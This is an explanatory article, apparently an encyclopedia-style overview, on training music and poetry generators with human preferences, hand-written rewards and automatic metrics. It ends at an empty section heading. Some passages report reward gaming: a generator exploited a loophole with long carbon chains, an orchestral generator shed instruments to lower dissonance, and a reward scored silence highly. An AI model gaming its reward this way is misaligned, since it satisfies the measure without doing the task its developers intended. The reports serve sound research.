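# Training music and poetry generators on human preferences

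## What is preference-based training of a music or verse generator?

Preference-based training is a way of improving a generative model, a program that produces text, sound or images. People say which of two or more outputs they like better, and a training program adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the ones they chose. Companies use the method to make chatbots more helpful. It is useful for music and poetry because a listener can often tell which of two tunes is better, but nobody can write down a formula that would let a computer do the same.

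Gwern Branwen's essay *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes a simple case, an experiment that ran from November 2019 to January 2020. A computer plays about ten seconds of each of two short folk tunes composed by a model and prints their notation on the screen. The listener presses 1 if the first tune is better, 2 if the second is, and 3 if they are equal. (A tie is recorded as two comparisons, with each tune winning once.) Hearing more tunes and less of each is worthwhile because the model composes from beginning to end, and a tune that starts badly will probably not turn out well. After enough answers have been collected, a training program fits a second network to predict them, then adjusts the composing model so that its tunes score higher with that network. The adjusted model composes new tunes, the listener rates some of them, and the cycle repeats.

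The generator is the model that produces the music or text. Papers on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, call it the policy.

### Poems, tunes and recordings as tokens

Most verse generators and many music generators treat a work as a sequence of tokens. A token is one unit from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and the computer stores it as a number.

For a poem, the units are words and pieces of words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Byte pair encoding builds this vocabulary by starting from single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often. A common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Capitals, punctuation and line breaks are encoded too, so a program can turn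 the tokens back into the same poem.

Symbolic music, which is music in the form of notes, can be stored as MIDI or ABC. MIDI records which note sounds and when, as an electronic keyboard would send it, while ABC spells a tune out in ordinary letters and digits. An ABC tune opens with a header that gives details such as title, metre and key. In the body, letters stand for pitches, digits for lengths and vertical strokes for barlines. Because ABC is plain text, GPT-2's vocabulary can encode it without conversion. In Branwen's data, the characters "X:", which open every tune, become the numbers 55 and 25, and the header line "M:2/4" becomes 44, 25, 17, 14, 19. Each tune fills a row of 256 numbers, with padding at the end if it is short. Other systems split the notation up differently. *NotaGen* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator of classical sheet music that predicts ABC one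 character at a time, with all the instruments' parts for a given bar on one line so that they stay aligned.

A recording consists of tens of thousands of numbers per second, which a separate network, the codec, compresses into a shorter sequence of tokens. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) calculates the length of this sequence for MusicGen, a 2023 model that turns written descriptions into music. Its codec cuts sound into 50 frames per second and describes each frame with four tokens, each from a table of 2,048 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the frame and the others correct it. That makes 200 tokens for a second of music and 6,000 for half a minute. Some codecs use fewer tokens. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a song generator from the company StepFun that uses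 one token per frame, from a table of 65,536 entries, so half a minute takes 1,500 tokens.

The format also determines what listeners judge. Two ABC tunes are played through the same synthesizer, so listeners mostly compare the notes. Two audio clips can also differ in voice, instruments and recording quality, but the listener still gives only one overall preference.

### Sampling and temperature

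A token-based generator works from left to right. At each step, it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A program then draws one entry at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence. Drawing entries this way is called sampling. MusicGen saves time by predicting the four tokens of a frame on a staggered schedule, several per step. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that "sample" also has two unrelated meanings in music technology. It can be a single numerical value in a waveform or an excerpt reused from someone else's recording.

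The generator starts each sequence from a prompt. Branwen's tunes start from only the characters "X:". NotaGen takes a period, a composer and a set of instruments, and StepFun's system takes lyrics and a description of the song. Because the generator samples randomly, a developer can run it twice on the same prompt to get two different pieces for a listener to compare.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the generator's choices are. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the next note has a probability of 0.6 of being A, 0.3 of being B and 0.1 of being C at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so A is chosen more often. At 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Low temperatures tend to give safe, repetitive pieces, and high ones give more surprises and more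 mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for continuing passages of fiction. Branwen found the default of 1 too high for generating tunes in the ordinary way, so he set it to 0.8 and limited each choice to the 40 most probable tokens. These settings don't change the generator itself, but they can change how good the output sounds, so a comparison between two generators means little unless the settings for both are known.

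### Diffusion

Some music generators are diffusion models, which revise the entire clip at every step instead of generating it from left to right. A diffusion model starts with random noise covering the clip's whole length, usually in a compressed form, and removes a little of the noise at each step until music is left. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that a program has mixed into real recordings. A longer clip requires more computation per step but no more steps, whereas a token-based generator needs more steps for every extra second.

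Many recent systems combine the two approaches. StepFun's generator can first write a plan in ABC notation, with key, tempo, chords and melody, and then generate audio tokens based on it. A close relative of a diffusion model then turns the tokens into sound, 30 seconds at a time. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, preference training can follow the main training of any of these designs. Diffusion models need adapted formulas because there is no direct way to calculate the probability they give to a finished clip.

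### Likelihood, rewards and preference pairs

Before people rate its output, a token-based generator learns from existing works by maximum likelihood. At each point in a poem or tune, the training program adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Over millions of works, this pushes the model toward giving the highest possible probability to everything in its training set, whether dull or fine.

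Preference training instead aims to maximize a reward, a number assigned to a finished piece, where higher means better. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Branwen gives music and poetry as examples of problems where "reward functions are impossible to write" and maximum likelihood is also an imperfect guide for generation.

People have to supply the scores. Reinforcement learning can need millions of scored pieces, but a patient listener may manage only a few thousand. A reward model is a network trained on the human ratings until it can score any output, even one nobody has heard, so it can score as many pieces as the generator's training requires. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and adjust the generator directly on the ratings.

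Both routes usually start from preference pairs, each made up of two outputs and a record of which one a person liked better. The two outputs normally answer the same prompt, so that they differ in how well they were done rather than in what the prompt asked for.

Some preference pairs in the literature are built without human ratings, which matters when estimating how many ratings are enough. *SongSage* (2026), on a model for song lyrics, treats a stronger language model's answers as preferred and a weaker one's as rejected, on the ground that real users' preferences are hard to collect and ethically sensitive. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet as the prompt, with Shakespeare's remaining eleven lines as the preferred continuation and a machine's as the rejected one. *How Far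 Can Pretrained LLMs Go in Symbolic Music?* (2026) includes a program that makes worse versions of real ABC tunes to pair with the originals by changing the key, swapping notes at random and deleting bars. Such pairs are easy to produce in large numbers, but they rely on an assumption about which version is better that no listener or reader has checked for each pair.

### The order of training

Preference training, which uses the pairs, comes last. The first stage, pretraining, trains the model by maximum likelihood on a very large, mixed collection. An optional second stage, fine-tuning, continues in much the same way on a smaller collection closer to what the developers want. The projects below all follow this order, though what each stage consists of varies a good deal.

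| Project | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, passages of fiction | Web text | A collection of books | 5,000 human choices among four continuations, for each of two styles |
| Branwen, folk tunes | Web text | Tunes in ABC notation | About 7,400 ratings by one listener |
| Wang and colleagues, classical scores | 1.6 million pieces in ABC notation | 8,948 classical works | Pairs from an automatic judge |
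| *SongSage*, song lyrics | General text, then lyrics | Examples of nine lyric tasks | About 9,000 pairs from a stronger and a weaker model |
| Feng and colleagues, songs as audio | More than 100 million songs | About 20 billion tokens, partly ranked by an automatic musicality score | About 2,000 pairs from music experts |

The figures in the last column are hard to compare directly. For StepFun's system, Feng and colleagues started from about 500 prompts, made four versions of each with different descriptions and lyrics, and generated four clips for every version. Experts ranked each group of four, and the developers kept only the two clips furthest apart in preference, so about 8,000 clips yielded 2,000 pairs. Branwen compared randomly drawn tunes two at a time and collected more than three times as many ratings but got no improvement, so the number of ratings alone evidently does not determine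 whether training helps.

### Where the method came from

People were guiding music programs well before preference-based training. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (2026) mentions GenJam, which evolved jazz solos under human guidance. The present method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs on tasks where a person can recognize good behaviour but can't specify or demonstrate it. They showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and trained a reward model on the choices, because they found that in some domains people compare more easily than they assign scores. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, asking people to choose the best of four continuations or summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2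 from human preferences* (2019) presents that work as a step toward safety techniques for machines that talk to people. OpenAI released the code, and within about two months Branwen was adapting it to poems and folk tunes. He dropped the poems first, because they took too long to rate and each one failed in its own way. In *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, Herremans and Roy (2025) identify MusicRL, a 2024 system trained on about 300,000 pairwise preferences, as the first music system to use human feedback at scale. Smaller projects have since used DPO to train on preferences, including those for sonnets and song lyrics described above.

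## Why is maximum likelihood an imperfect target for music and verse?

Maximum likelihood trains a generator to resemble its training set, which holds weak works as well as fine ones. The formula for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, shows how close the resemblance is meant to be. For a work x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss adds up one penalty per token:

loss(x) = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

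Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the generator assigns to the second token given the first. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and a very unexpected one adds a lot. Multiplying all these probabilities gives the probability of the whole work, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total loss is −log p(x).

Now let d(x) be the probability of drawing the work x from the data. Averaged over the data, the loss splits into two parts:

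average loss = −Σ d(x) log d(x) + Σ d(x) log [d(x) / p(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(data || model), which measures how far the generator's probabilities are from those of the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree on every work. Reducing the loss therefore means reducing this divergence, as *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also derives. An ideal generator by this measure would produce every kind of work exactly as often as it appears in the data.

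Suppose that 10% of a corpus is excellent. A generator that imitates the corpus perfectly will produce excellent work 10% of the time. If a generator produced excellent work half the time, its divergence from the data would be at least 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37, and more maximum likelihood training would push it back toward 10%. A flawless judge could improve on the perfect imitator's 10% without changing the generator, by picking the best of ten samples. The chance that at least one of the ten is excellent is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

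Even a perfect imitator would have this fault. Real generators are imperfect, and that brings further trouble.

### Tokens and whole works

The penalties add up to −log p(x), so in a sense the loss measures the whole work. But an imperfect generator has to make mistakes somewhere, and the loss penalizes each one according to the token's probability, regardless of its effect on the piece. Suppose a folk tune of 256 tokens should end on the home note of its key. A generator that gives this note a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9 spoils half of its endings instead of a tenth, but the loss rises by log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, which is only 0.002 per token.

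Bjare, Lattner and Widmer (2023), in *Exploring Sampling Techniques for Generating Melodies with a Transformer Language Model*, trained a generator on a collection of 45,849 Irish folk tunes and got an average loss of 0.30 per token on tunes it had not seen. When they raised the generator's temperature just far enough for the tunes to sound worse, the loss rose to 0.31. When they instead added random noise to the network's weights, again stopping as soon as they could hear the damage, it rose to 0.36. The damage was only just audible in both cases, but the noise raised the loss six times as much as the temperature change did, so a small difference in loss is a poor guide to how two generators will sound.

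The problem is probably worse for recordings. MusicGen needs 6,000 tokens for half a minute of music, and three quarters of them only refine the sound of a frame that an earlier token has already roughly encoded. Relatively few tokens depend on whether the chorus comes back. Writing a plan first, as StepFun's generator can, reduces this problem. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe systems of this kind in which a separate model writes the plan and has its own loss, so fine acoustic detail no longer outweighs the long-range decisions.

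### Exposure bias

During training, the generator predicts each token from the real tokens before it. When it composes, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Generalization in Generation* (2019) traces the concern to papers from 2015 and 2016. One bad token may create a context unlike anything in the training set, which makes the next token worse, and the errors may accumulate.

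Small error rates matter a great deal if a piece never recovers from an error. With a 0.5% chance of an error at each token, 28% of 256-token pieces would have no errors (0.995²⁵⁶). At 6,000 tokens almost none would, and the error rate would have to fall to about 0.02% to get back to 28%.

Researchers disagree about whether generators recover from their own errors. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that if the average error per token is ε when the context is real, the total over T tokens lies between Tε, with no build-up, and T²ε, with the worst possible build-up. They had a small GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens and used a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the truth. The total error grew almost with the square of the length. Compared with no build-up, it was 61% higher when the model always took the most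 probable token, 39% higher with ordinary sampling at temperature 1 and 25% higher at temperature 1.2. The usual loss correlated almost perfectly with the error per token (0.9997) but only loosely with the accumulated error (0.40).

He and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that if a generator's own mistakes throw it off course, it should write much better after a passage of real text than after a passage of its own. Paid raters scored 20-token continuations of both kinds of passage from 0 to 5. Average quality was 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own. The gap in how well the continuation fitted the passage was about 3%. Neither gap clearly widened with length. When they shuffled the words of the passage, the continuation was worse at first but improved as the model kept writing.

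The two results can be reconciled, because He and colleagues asked people about short stretches of ordinarily sampled text, while Arora and colleagues studied much longer stretches and found that errors built up most when the text was generated without random sampling. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) also reports that human ratings of a likelihood-trained model fell sharply on long outputs, while those of a model trained with a different objective stayed fairly steady. So the 28% calculated above is too pessimistic for a generator that can recover from a wrong note, but long pieces do seem to be at risk.

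There is much less evidence for music. *Music Generation based on Generative Adversarial Networks with Transformer* (2023) tested whether another kind of training relieves exposure bias, but the results were too noisy to be statistically significant. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (2025) is more encouraging. Its system improvises chords while someone plays a melody, so it can't revise its earlier choices. After reinforcement learning, it adapted well to mistakes, and listeners preferred it to the version trained by likelihood alone. However, it also learned from a second model that could see the whole melody, so reduced exposure bias may not account for all of the gain. *Expressive Music Data Processing and Generation* (2025) takes a simpler approach, using the uncertainty of the model's predictions to identify and discard sequences that have gone wrong.

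### Why the most probable sequences are dull

Searching for the most probable piece to avoid sampling mistakes works badly, because the most probable sequence can be quite unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That run is about 11 million times as probable as any particular run of 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are so many mixed runs that 100 heads will practically never come up.

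In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found the same in language. They used GPT-2 Large to continue web pages for up to 200 tokens and counted how often the text ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. They also calculated perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step.

| How the tokens were chosen | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
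|---|---|---|
| Human writing, for comparison | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, keeping the 16 most probable partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the whole vocabulary | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Language models assign much lower probability to text written by people than to their own most likely outputs. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is partly because speakers avoid stating the obvious. Sampling from the whole vocabulary, however, makes text too unpredictable. Tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose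 combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. It therefore allows many options where many words would fit and few where the next word is nearly certain.

The table also shows that a developer can't use the generator's own probabilities to score quality, because loops get the highest scores.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that, for most phrases, each repetition makes the next one more probable. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that helps explain how such loops start. As a musical example, suppose that real tunes repeat the last phrase 30% of the time and otherwise go on to whichever of ten continuations suits the tune. A generator that hasn't learned which one suits maximizes likelihood by giving each of them 7%. Repeating the phrase, still at 30%, is then by far the most probable choice, although real tunes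 usually move on.

### How much repetition remains

The figures in the table are for a 2019 model. Newer open models loop much less in ordinary prose. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, report that at default settings Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose and Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. For structured text such as data records, the rates were 21% and 16%. The header of an ABC tune resembles a data record, though Chen and Wang did not test music.

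Models also tend to repeat themselves when given almost no prompt. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models openings as bare as "Actually," or a punctuation mark, without the usual chat formatting. They counted an output as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and made up at least 5% of the text. DeepSeek models did this in 1.9% of outputs and Qwen models in 10.3%, and most of these loops continued to the length limit. Branwen's "X:" is a similarly bare prompt.

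Nucleus sampling can make a loop permanent. Once the loop's next token has a probability above the threshold, the sampler can choose no other. When Chen and Wang repeated test phrases up to 200 times with a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the phrases were locked in this way by the end. No phrases were locked when the sampler could choose from every token.

A blunt penalty on repeated tokens has side effects. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty turned the stock phrase "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". Such a penalty would also damage refrains in poems and recurring phrases in tunes. *MuPT* (2024), which presents a model that writes ABC notation, counts repeat signs and similarity between parts of a piece as evidence of good structure. Music needs some repetition, but it is hard to tell a reprise from a stuck loop.

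### What likelihood can do without preferences

One argument for keeping maximum likelihood is that it extracts more information from each work. A poem provides a training signal at every token, while a choice between two poems provides at most one bit. Another argument is that earlier alternatives did poorly. He et al. cite several studies in which text generators trained to fool a second network did no better than those trained with maximum likelihood, and sometimes did worse. A developer can therefore keep maximum likelihood and improve something else.

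A larger model makes fewer mistakes per token, so it derails and loops less often. Holtzman and colleagues doubted that size alone would solve the problem, and so far it has only reduced it. Pipis and colleagues tested two related models on competition mathematics at low temperature and found loops in 76% of answers from the one with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% from the one with 32 billion. But a larger model also imitates the weak works in the corpus more accurately.

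One way to clean the training data is to remove duplicates and repetitive text, which helps prevent loops. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models repeat themselves more when their training text does, and that reducing attention to repeated words during training largely prevents this. However, the data doesn't fully explain the loops. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared model families of similar size trained on the same text. When shown only the last two tokens and made to take the most probable next one, some ended up repeating a single token forever and others did not. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that loops have also returned in models that reason at length, where filters designed for repeated words can miss a repeated line of argument. Removing repetitive text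 is awkward for folk tunes, because repetition is part of what the generator is supposed to learn.

Removing bad works is the other kind of cleaning, and it changes the target. If a developer throws out half of the ordinary works in the example above and keeps all the excellent ones, the excellent share rises from 10% to 18%, and so does the share a perfect imitator produces. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Branwen judged that the results of his preference training were not dramatically better than those he might have got from more thorough cleaning, a larger model or stricter selection of samples.

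Better sampling removes unlikely tokens that would derail a piece and avoids the dullness of always choosing the most probable token. How much it helps depends on the generator. Bjare and colleagues found that cutting off improbable tokens could make tunes from their damaged generators more musical, but could reduce variety and structure in tunes from the undamaged one. Sampling settings can compensate for a poor fit to the data, but they add no information about which tunes are good.

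Quality labels directly address the problem of weak works. The developer puts a label such as "5 stars" in front of each work during training and then prompts the generator with the top label. The loss is unchanged, but the generator now learns a separate distribution for each label. How well this works depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose 10% of the corpus is excellent, and the labeller gives five stars to 80% of the excellent works and, by mistake, to 10% of the rest. Five-star works then make up 17% of the corpus, and excellent five-star works make up 8%, so a perfect imitator prompted with "5 stars" would produce excellent works 47% of the time. That is a large gain over the 10% it would produce without labels, even though the labeller is fairly careless.

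Branwen doubted that it would work in practice, because quality is subtler than author or genre, which generators do learn from labels. He questioned the arithmetic's assumption that the generator can learn what the five-star works have in common. Developers of music systems have tried it anyway. LeVo 2, a song generator, uses labels for musicality, and Modrzejewski and colleagues mention filtering with networks that predict aesthetic quality.

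The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning on selected works. If the same labeller picked the works, a model that imitated the selection perfectly would also produce excellent work 47% of the time. NotaGen was fine-tuned on classical works, which is a similar kind of selection. But a stricter selection leaves fewer works, and there must be enough left to learn from.

Labels and selections also come from human judgement, often made earlier by an anthology's editor or a popular song's audience. But they can't cover mistakes peculiar to the generator. Hardly any published tune repeats one bar for a page, so no label in the corpus marks that as bad. A listener who hears the generator do it can immediately identify it as a mistake.

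## Why not write a reward function by hand?

A program can detect a bar that repeats for a page as well as a listener can. It can also check that a melody stays in its key and within a singer's range, that a sonnet has fourteen lines and, with a pronouncing dictionary, that the lines rhyme and have the right number of syllables. People who know the rules mostly agree on the answers, though some cases are debatable ("fire" can count as one syllable or two). But they disagree about whether a melody is moving or an image is fresh, and nobody has written a test for either. Anyone who writes a reward by hand therefore has to score what a program can check and hope that higher scores lead to better music or verse.

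### Rules from a textbook

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 MIDI songs, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules inspired by a textbook on composing melodies. The rules encouraged a melody to:

- stay in key and start on the tonic, the home note of the key
- resolve its leaps
- have a single highest note and a single lowest note
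- use harmonious intervals
- play short motifs and repeat them
- avoid closely resembling itself one, two or three beats later
- avoid repeating the same note too many times

Jaques and colleagues knew that this list was incomplete, so they also wanted the generator to keep what it had learned from real songs. They trained it to maximize

average reward / c − KL(generator || reference model)

The second term is a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's probabilities move away from those of the reference model (the generator before this training). A smaller c gives the rules more weight. The table shows results for one of the three trained versions, measured on 100,000 melodies.

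| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessively repeated stretch | 63.3% | 0.02% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 90.0% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 59.4% |
| Melodies with a single lowest note | 49.4% | 58.3% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 73.8% |

Two of the seven measures got worse. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the measure for the highest note did so because the reward function gave a melody only 3 points for it but deducted 100 for every excessively repeated note. Somebody has to choose such numbers, because music theory doesn't specify them.

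In 192 paired comparisons, online raters clearly preferred melodies from all three versions to those from the original generator. One version put 28.7% of its notes out of key, never started on the tonic and resolved fewer leaps than the original. But it also nearly eliminated the repeated notes and used far more motifs, and these two changes probably explain much of what listeners liked. The original generator was also poor enough that fixing one obvious fault could make a large difference.

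Jaques and colleagues also trained a generator on the rules alone, without the penalty. The reference model gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options. Following the rules was evidently not enough to make a melody resemble a real one. In a second experiment, on chemical formulas, the generator earned high scores through a loophole, writing long chains of carbon atoms, until the researchers added a penalty for that too.

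### Four scores for Chinese quatrains

For verse, Yi, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Poetry Generation with Mutual Reinforcement Learning*, wrote an automatic reward for each of the criteria that experts use to judge Chinese poems. They trained the generator on the weighted sum of these rewards with REINFORCE, a simple form of policy gradient, which is reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring samples more probable. They kept the likelihood loss in the objective because the generator tended to ignore the requested topic without it. Twelve experts then rated 320 quatrains from 1 to 5, with three experts scoring each poem.

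| Criterion | What the automatic reward measures | Before | After | Human poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether each line's probability under a language model is near the average for real lines | 3.28 | 4.05 | 4.14 |
| Coherence | How much more probable each line becomes given the lines before it | 2.77 | 3.81 | 4.11 |
| Meaning | How distinctive the words are | 2.63 | 3.68 | 4.16 |
| Overall quality | Whether a classifier labels the poem as a machine's, an ordinary poet's or a masterpiece | 2.58 | 3.60 | 3.97 |

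The fluency reward penalizes lines that are too probable, as well as those that are too improbable, because the most probable lines are dull. The meaning reward uses TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives a word more weight if it is rare in the corpus. Yi and colleagues chose it because their original generator overused stock phrases such as "don't know" and "no one". They call the meaning reward a rough attempt, but the experts' score for meaning rose by one point.

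The automatic rewards still differed from the experts' judgments of how close the generator had come to human poets. Its automatic meaning score nearly matched theirs (0.613 against 0.625), but the experts saw the widest gap in meaning. A poem can score well by using distinctive words without conveying much meaning. The generator's automatic fluency score was far below the human poets' (0.207 against 0.582), though the experts saw hardly any difference in fluency.

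Some of the improvement came from training two generators at once and letting each learn from the other. The weighted reward rose by 14% with one generator and by 31% with two. The overall-quality reward isn't really a written rule, because its classifier learned from 9,465 poems already regarded as masterpieces and so relies on earlier readers' taste. None of the four rewards checks rhyme or metre, although rules for those would have been easier to write.

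### Rules as a source of preference pairs

Written rules can also replace the listener in preference training. In *Aligning Language Models for Lyric-to-Melody Generation with Rule-Based Musical Constraints*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to set lyrics to music, writing each note as a syllable, a pitch and a length. They had it produce several melodies for each of 20,000 lyrics and checked each melody against five rules. The program must be able to read the output, and the syllables must match the lyrics. The melody must not repeat the same pitch on too many neighbouring notes. Note lengths must be reasonable, with a longer note at the end, and every pitch must lie within an ordinary vocal range.

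Meng and colleagues paired melodies that passed all five rules with ones that failed, and used these preference pairs for DPO. For about 10% of the data, no melody passed, so they trained on those failures with a related method that needs only examples of what to avoid. Violations of each rule fell substantially. The similarity between the mix of pitches in generated and human melodies also rose, from 27.0% to 33.9% in Chinese and from 30.4% to 32.4% in English.

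Ten volunteers with musical backgrounds gave the final system a mean opinion score of 3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for human melodies and 3.26 for the best earlier system. But they did not hear the version without rule training, so the effect of the rules can't be separated from the effect of fine-tuning on 1.3 million pairs of lyrics and melodies.

### What automatic measures of recordings miss

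For recordings, there is no list of notes to check. Developers instead use networks that turn sound into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sounds close together. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the default measure for most of the past decade's work was Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fréchet Audio Distance* to evaluate programs that clean up poor recordings. Their network turns each second of sound into 128 numbers. The formula then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers for generated clips (g) and real recordings (r):

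FAD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + trace(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2√(ΣᵣΣ_g))

The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spread. Lower scores are better, and a system scores zero if both the average and the spread match. Like maximum likelihood, FAD therefore favours resemblance to a collection, whether the collection is good or bad. It also scores sets of clips, so a developer can't use it to judge which of two clips is better.

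Kilgour and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between FAD and human judgements, better than the older measures they tested. But their raters compared two distorted versions of the same five seconds of music and chose the one that sounded more like a studio recording, so the quality of the composition didn't affect their choices. *MuQ-Eval* (2026) cites a rank correlation of only 0.14 between FAD with its original embedding and people's preferences among clips generated from text. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Another measure, using embeddings from a network trained on music, reached 0.62.

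*Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) lists several metrics specific to symbolic music, including the share of notes that belong to the scale and the consistency of the rhythm. Researchers use them to compare generated pieces with a reference corpus, so these metrics also measure resemblance.

The CLAP score measures how well a clip matches a written description. CLAP trains a sound network and a text network together so that a recording and its description get similar embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. MuLan scores work similarly with a different pair of networks. Neither score measures quality directly, since a dull piano waltz can match the words "piano waltz" as closely as a lovely one does.

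Automatic scores such as CLAP and MuLan are unreliable even for measuring how well music matches its prompt. *YuE* (2025), a report on an open song generator, found that the CLAP score's correlations with human judgements of how well songs followed instructions ranged from −0.25 to 0.14. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that MuLan scores did not agree with listeners' judgements in the MusicRL project either. In *YuE*, a much cruder measure, a system's vocal range, correlated above 0.85 with ratings of its musicality. But vocal range isn't a safe reward, because a generator could raise it just by adding a few very high notes.

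### Combining several automatic rewards

If each measure covers only one aspect of quality, a developer can require a clip to do well on several. *MR-FlowDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained text-to-music models, close relatives of diffusion models, on three rewards. The first was the CLAP score, the second came from a network that predicts human ratings of production quality, and the third was meant to capture musical consistency. For the third, a network sorted moments of music into 1,024 types, and the reward measured how confidently it assigned each moment to a type. Silence and noise also scored highly, so Ziv and colleagues had to set an upper limit.

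They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 descriptions. They kept a pair of clips only if one beat the other on all three rewards, by a very large margin on at least one. They then trained on 90,000 of these pairs with DPO. They also put the reward values into the text prompt and asked for very high values when generating.

Listeners preferred the smaller trained model to its starting point by a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 25 ± 12 percentage points overall and 20 points for musicality. During training, however, FAD rose from 2.70 to 6.47, which should mean worse sound. The CLAP score fell from 0.29 to 0.28, although listeners thought the trained model followed the descriptions better, by 24 points. A developer who relied on those two measures would have rejected the model that listeners preferred.

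In a separate test, tempo variation rose from 7.8 to 8.4 beats per minute after training on the CLAP score alone, but fell to 6.0 after training on all three rewards. So automatic rewards can produce improvements that people hear, but the production-quality reward was itself trained on human ratings.

### The orchestra that lost its players

A single reward can also improve one quality at the expense of another. In *SymphonyGen*, He, Nan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of orchestral MIDI to sound like film and game music. For each piece, a program synthesized the score as audio, computed the audio's embedding and compared it with the average embedding of five cinematic game tracks. The closer the match, the higher the reward. They trained the generator with GRPO, a version of policy gradient that compares each piece with others from the same prompt, here 32 orchestrations of the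 same chords.

Average dissonance fell from 0.777 to 0.402 on their scale. The average number of instrumental tracks playing also fell, from 15.35 to 6.04, compared with 10.75 in the generator's training music. The two changes may be connected, since fewer instruments leave fewer notes to clash.

He, Nan and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a bonus for more tracks, such as 0.2 × tanh(tracks / 4). The average rose only to 7.78, partly because tanh levels off quickly. Going from 6 tracks to 15 adds less than 0.02 to the reward. Yet some listeners complained that the orchestration was too full. A larger bonus would presumably have brought back more instruments, but the reward does not measure which instruments a passage needs.

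General listeners rated the system significantly above two earlier ones for quality, coherence and preference, but the ten listeners with musical training showed no significant preference. The system also filtered its chord sequences and avoided dissonant notes during sampling, so the test doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

### Criteria written in words

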